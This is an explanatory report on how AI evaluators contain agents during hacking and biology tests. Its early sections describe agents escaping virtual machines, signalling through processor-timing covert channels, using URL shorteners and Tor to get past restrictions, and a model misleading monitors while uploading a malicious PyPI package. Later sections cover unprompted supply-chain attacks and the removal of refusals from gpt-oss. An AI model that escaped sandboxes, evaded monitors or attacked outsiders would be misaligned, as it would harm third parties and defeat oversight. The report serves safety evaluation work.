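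Many people have urged developers to disconnect their models from the internet. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly all his posts drew five to ten such comments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He replied that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

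By "isolation", Adler meant disconnecting the whole data centre, so that even staff couldn't reach it remotely. OpenAI has cut off only the agents and the computers they run on. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI says complete isolation isn't feasible at present, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. Within a month of the engineer's complaint, his employer had shown that isolating the agents and their computers was possible, at least for training, but Adler's objection to disconnecting the whole data centre still stands.

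Even the narrower kind can leak, as OpenAI found when it set teams of its strongest models to attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some escaped from virtual machines, simulated computers meant to keep an agent away from the real one underneath. Others communicated between supposedly isolated tasks by changing what a processor kept in its short-term memory and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and shared repairs with several open-source projects.

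In its summary of the result, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI claims only that the agents found no way to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, or one that would set off an alarm too late. OpenAI expects that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses, and it says the Hugging Face break-in showed that developers shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running agents in sealed environments).

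Evaluators can also choose a design between an open connection and none.

| Design | What the agent can reach | What the test loses | How outsiders could still suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Saved pages and imitation services | Fresh information and real people's reactions | A fault in the replica leads to the live site |
| Approved destinations | A few live sites, through a gateway | Most of the web | The agent misuses a permitted site |
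| Human approval | Whatever a reviewer allows | Speed and scale | A tired reviewer allows a harmful request |

Replicas protect outsiders best if they fail safely. In one of Anthropic's October cases, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. A well-designed replica would end the run as soon as the copy became unavailable. If the test concerns deception, the replica also needs simulated people. An AI model playing a software maintainer may not be as suspicious as the real maintainer who refused the code from AISI's agent.

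An allowlist suits tasks that need one or two live services, but the evaluator must also limit what the agent can do on those services. An allowlist that included PyPI would have let Mythos 5 upload its malicious package unless the gateway permitted only downloads. A local copy of the registry would be even safer. Restrictions on reading are also harder to enforce than they look. Anthropic limited the length of the URLs that some of its tools would fetch, partly to block attacks hidden in long ones, but several models, including Claude Opus 5, got round the limit with free URL shorteners.

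Human approval works for small tests. If each run makes ten outside requests and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, AISI's 122 runs in July would have taken about ten hours to review, and 5,000 simulations would take more than 400 hours. Irregular's customers usually want results within two or three days. Reviewers who see mostly harmless requests will probably also start approving them without much thought. The evaluator could require human approval only for the few actions that change something outside the test, such as creating an account or sending a message.

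### What AISI learned from simulated outsiders

In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a replica with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. The model carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or a service that the real target relies on. The targets of these attacks were outside the scope but simulated, so AISI could let the attacks finish and measure how often they happened, whereas in July its staff had to stop every run.

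Evaluators who remove internet access need to add simulated third parties outside the permitted area, which the agent could attack, if they want to learn how it treats real ones. A sealed network containing only the authorised target would have protected outsiders just as well, but GPT-6 Astra would have had no chance to misbehave, and the report might have recorded a rate of zero.

AISI could compare the two models without harming anyone outside the test, and the comparison is more useful than either percentage. Readers can't take 29.2 per cent as the rate at which GPT-6 Astra would attack real companies, because the scenario encouraged attacks and the public version has its filters on. The model may also have identified the scenario as a simulation, which could have made attacks more or less likely. Even so, a model that attacked more than four times as often as its predecessor should have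 closer containment in the next test.

### How do you monitor a test that consists of attacks?

In a hacking test, an agent is supposed to carry out the kinds of attacks that most security software looks for. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag these assigned actions. Monitoring has to be tailored to the design of the particular test, because scanning a network may be the assignment in one run and an intrusion in another.

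Real incidents are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the runs that leave the scope and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one run in 10,000 leaves the scope, 100,000 runs would produce nine or ten true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff would find about one real incident per hundred alarms they checked, and would be tempted to stop checking. If the evaluator reduced false alarms to one per 1,000 runs, about one alarm in eleven would be real.

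A monitor can avoid part of the problem by checking where an action goes instead of whether it looks like an attack. Irregular's instructions gave the fictional company's internal addresses, so a simple rule that blocked or flagged traffic to any other address would have had a good chance of catching the break-ins at the real company with the same name. AISI discovered its incident in a similar way. Its agent was using Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub. The institute's general security monitoring detected the unusual connection without identifying the attack.

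The method fails when the destination is allowed. An upload of malicious code to GitHub and a harmless download from it both connect to the same site, so a person or a model has to judge the content. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can help, but OpenAI points out that they depend on the model writing down what it intends. The model's false arguments can also mislead these monitors, as Anthropic found with the PyPI package.

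Parnes suggests using records that the agent can't write to, such as the logs that a login service or database keeps of who did what. He wants companies to check the agent's report of its own actions against those logs. He also criticises the American agencies for leaving accounts and access tokens, which agents act through, out of the layers they want operators to monitor. His company sells security monitoring, but using independent logs is sensible, and it would also help outsiders detect an intrusion that the evaluator has missed.

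A monitor protects outsiders only if someone or something can act on its alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay arises because the system uses stored permissions instead of checking every request afresh. If the system breaks down, it refuses all requests. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers keep changing the code of their experiments.

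The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, though, and the summer's delays came before it. AISI's staff reacted quickly to their alert, but by then the out-of-scope actions had been going on for three days. Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has done. Mythos 5's package would have stayed on PyPI after the model stopped, and more systems could have installed it until someone took it down.

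### Does the law require such tests, or restrict them?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. By default, the category includes models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers must also assess systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

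The code of practice adds detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to run rigorous evaluations, with red teaming as one suggested method, and to match the elicitation that likely attackers could manage. OpenAI says its safety and security practices align with the code. On balance, these commitments push developers towards harder tests, because weak elicitation could make a dangerous model look safe.

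Neither the code nor the AI Act contains a general rule about whose systems a test may touch. The code calls for sandboxes, but mainly to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, apply to reports to the authorities, so an outsider could learn of an intrusion later than the regulator. The AI Act requires informed consent from participants in certain real-world trials, but that rule covers trials of high-risk systems for their intended purpose, which for a chatbot does not include breaking into companies.

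The limits on conduct therefore come mostly from other laws. An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to punish intentional unauthorised access to a computer system, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Article 55 provides no exemption from those laws. An evaluator who deliberately let an agent break into a stranger's server could face prosecution even if the work helped a developer meet its duty to test.

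## How is a capability tested when the real trial would be too dangerous?

In hacking tests, evaluators can protect outsiders by giving the agent simulated targets to attack. Biology has no equivalent, because a dangerous pathogen made for a test is as dangerous as one made for an attack. Evaluators may not make such a pathogen to test whether an AI model helps someone produce it, however capable models become. They instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need much the same knowledge or skill, and then have to argue that the results carry over to the real task.

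Testers usually want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet alone.

### From exam questions to the laboratory bench

The simplest proxy for a dangerous trial is a set of knowledge questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with AI models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves. The novices used older models, which explains part of the gap between their score and that of the latest models. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so a model's own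 score can overstate what a beginner could achieve with it.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study is weakened by the fact that only ten people took the written tests and everyone knew whether they had a model. Still, the effect is large, and the study tested people using models rather than models alone.

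A model's correct answer doesn't show that anyone could act on it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, is a little closer to practice because its 100 tasks use raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones. But it tests only whether a model can interpret an experiment, which doesn't show that someone could carry one out.

Expert review of plans covers more of the route to a weapon. Participants write a plan with or without a model's help, and specialists judge whether it would work. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its trials for Claude 4, found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections. A plan shows whether someone can choose a sensible order of steps, which separate questions don't. But nobody may carry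 out the plan to check the grade, so a reviewer can overlook a mistake that would ruin the attempt, or mark down a step that would have worked. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state how far human graders agreed. That would expose careless grading, though graders with the same training may share the same mistakes.

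The most realistic substitute is laboratory work on a harmless proxy. It tests manual skill and the ability to notice when something is going wrong. Biologists call these abilities tacit knowledge because people learn them mostly by practice. The work leaves out the dangerous agent, and usually also leaves out obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory without attracting attention.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

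*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to request.

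The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. In the group with models, four people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without. Two more successes would have given the group with models the higher rate.

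The other results slightly favour the people with models. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely.

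The trial was too small for the success rates observed. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The evidence supports little more than that, and it applies to novices using models from mid-2025.

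### Was it the hands or the advice?

Some people took the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public from amateurs. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, tested this reading against the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggests that most failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

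The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 21 per cent. The higher figure may overestimate how well the rest of the group would have done, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better with their hands. Even so, much of the failure happened in a step that people can do entirely at a computer, and the models often gave bad advice there. Developers can improve that advice more easily than they can improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial might well find more uplift, but no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

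Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that relying on laboratory inexperience is a weak security strategy because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI models learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. However, few participants completed the whole sequence, which counts against it.

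The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An attacker with months to practise might learn to ask better questions, but an attacker without a laboratory as well equipped as the trial's would face problems that the participants did not. It is unclear which difference matters more.

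In a post published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial explains why such evidence arrives late. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The post proposes running one about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests still predict anything. It also notes that the trial directly addressed only novices. A study of whether models help expert teams with new designs would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

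Even a precise measure of uplift would not measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows why a 1.4-fold increase in success does not imply a 1.4-fold increase in danger.

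### Training a model towards its worst case

Twice-yearly trials make sense only if a developer can correct a mistake afterwards. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards. The developer can't do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and retrain it.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company imitated a determined misuser. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse, until it refused almost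 nothing. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

One test asked for long written answers about biological threats. Experts scored about 20 per cent, and the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A retrained version that did answer beat the experts. Testing only the released version would have measured its refusals, which an attacker can remove.

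Overall, though, the retrained model performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and still trailed experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with a browser. Training for hacking made little difference, and no version got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

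METR (2025), an outside reviewer, made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's method, but OpenAI had limited the review to ideas it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. The model card separately lists the recommendations OpenAI implemented and those it did not adopt. An attacker has no such deadline and keeps the model for good, so "worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI could produce in the time it allowed.

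Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were limited and their tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. But they also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They warn that comparing each release only with existing models could let small steps add up to a dangerous one. The comparison with o3 may also leave only a thin margin, because OpenAI had begun to treat a newer model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier.

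Most of the tests were also harmless proxies, and no beginners took part. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners did with ordinary models, while Wallace and colleagues measured what experts could train a model to do. Neither study shows what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model that an expert had retrained.

### Repair first, then publish

OpenAI didn't release the retrained models and described their training only in outline, because a full account would have helped the people it was worried about. The same problem is more serious when a test finds a weakness in a public defence.

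Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order codes for a known dangerous protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested whether AI design software could alter such proteins enough to get past the check. Thousands of altered versions did. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

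This kept the test safe but left open whether the altered proteins would still do harm. A version that no longer works is no threat, so counting every version that got past screening would exaggerate the danger. Wittmann and colleagues therefore emphasise that their repairs greatly improved detection of the versions more likely to keep the original function, though that likelihood is itself a computer's prediction. According to a comment published by the Science Media Centre, screening looks for known proteins of concern, and predicting the danger of entirely new ones remains a significant challenge.

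The researchers published their article in *Science* after they and their partners had developed and deployed the repairs. *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page about the work, lists an internal Microsoft report from October 2023. That month the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read an early paper and told the team that they probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *Science* article appeared almost two years later. Access to the data is tiered, so the more hazardous material is harder to obtain than the article.

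Tiered publication can also work for tests of AI models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement with the results. Readers then have to trust the body, but that is better than trusting only the developer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and gave its approval. Two of the trial's funders had seats on the board, so it was not fully independent.

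Withholding part of a method may offer less protection as AI improves. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can reconstruct specialised biology software from limited public information. If they can, a developer who publishes half of a method may have revealed more than it intended.

### What can hacking tests borrow?

Evaluators of hacking skills could start as biologists do, by establishing what nobody may do, and then look for the best evidence available within that limit. AISI instead designed its July test by starting from what a real attacker would have.

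A comparison group would be useful in cyber tests too, because a model's score on a cyber range doesn't show how much it adds to what a criminal could already do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, held between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people of differing skill attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial resembles the biology trial, except that participants could practise real attack techniques on machines set up for the purpose.

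The analogy starts to fail at that exception, because a copied network runs the same software as the original. Breaking into the copy takes the same skill, and the evaluator can delete the compromised copy and start again. No proxy in biology comes so close to the dangerous task. Repetition is also far cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attack on Zero Energy, the $1.9 million spent on the biology trial would pay for about 11,000 attacks. Evaluators of hacking skills therefore have less excuse for stopping at knowledge questions or for using live targets.

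Copying also creates dangers. Malicious code that escapes from a test can spread in minutes, and an agent may itself look for a way out. A newly discovered software flaw is dangerous as soon as someone writes it down. A patch protects only the users who install it, whereas a modest number of DNA suppliers can update their screening together.

The copy is also limited by its least realistic part, which is usually the people. Evaluators who want to test whether an agent can deceive a software maintainer are in much the same position as the biologists, because they are not allowed to try the deception on an unwitting person. A simulated maintainer may be too trusting, and a volunteer may be too suspicious.
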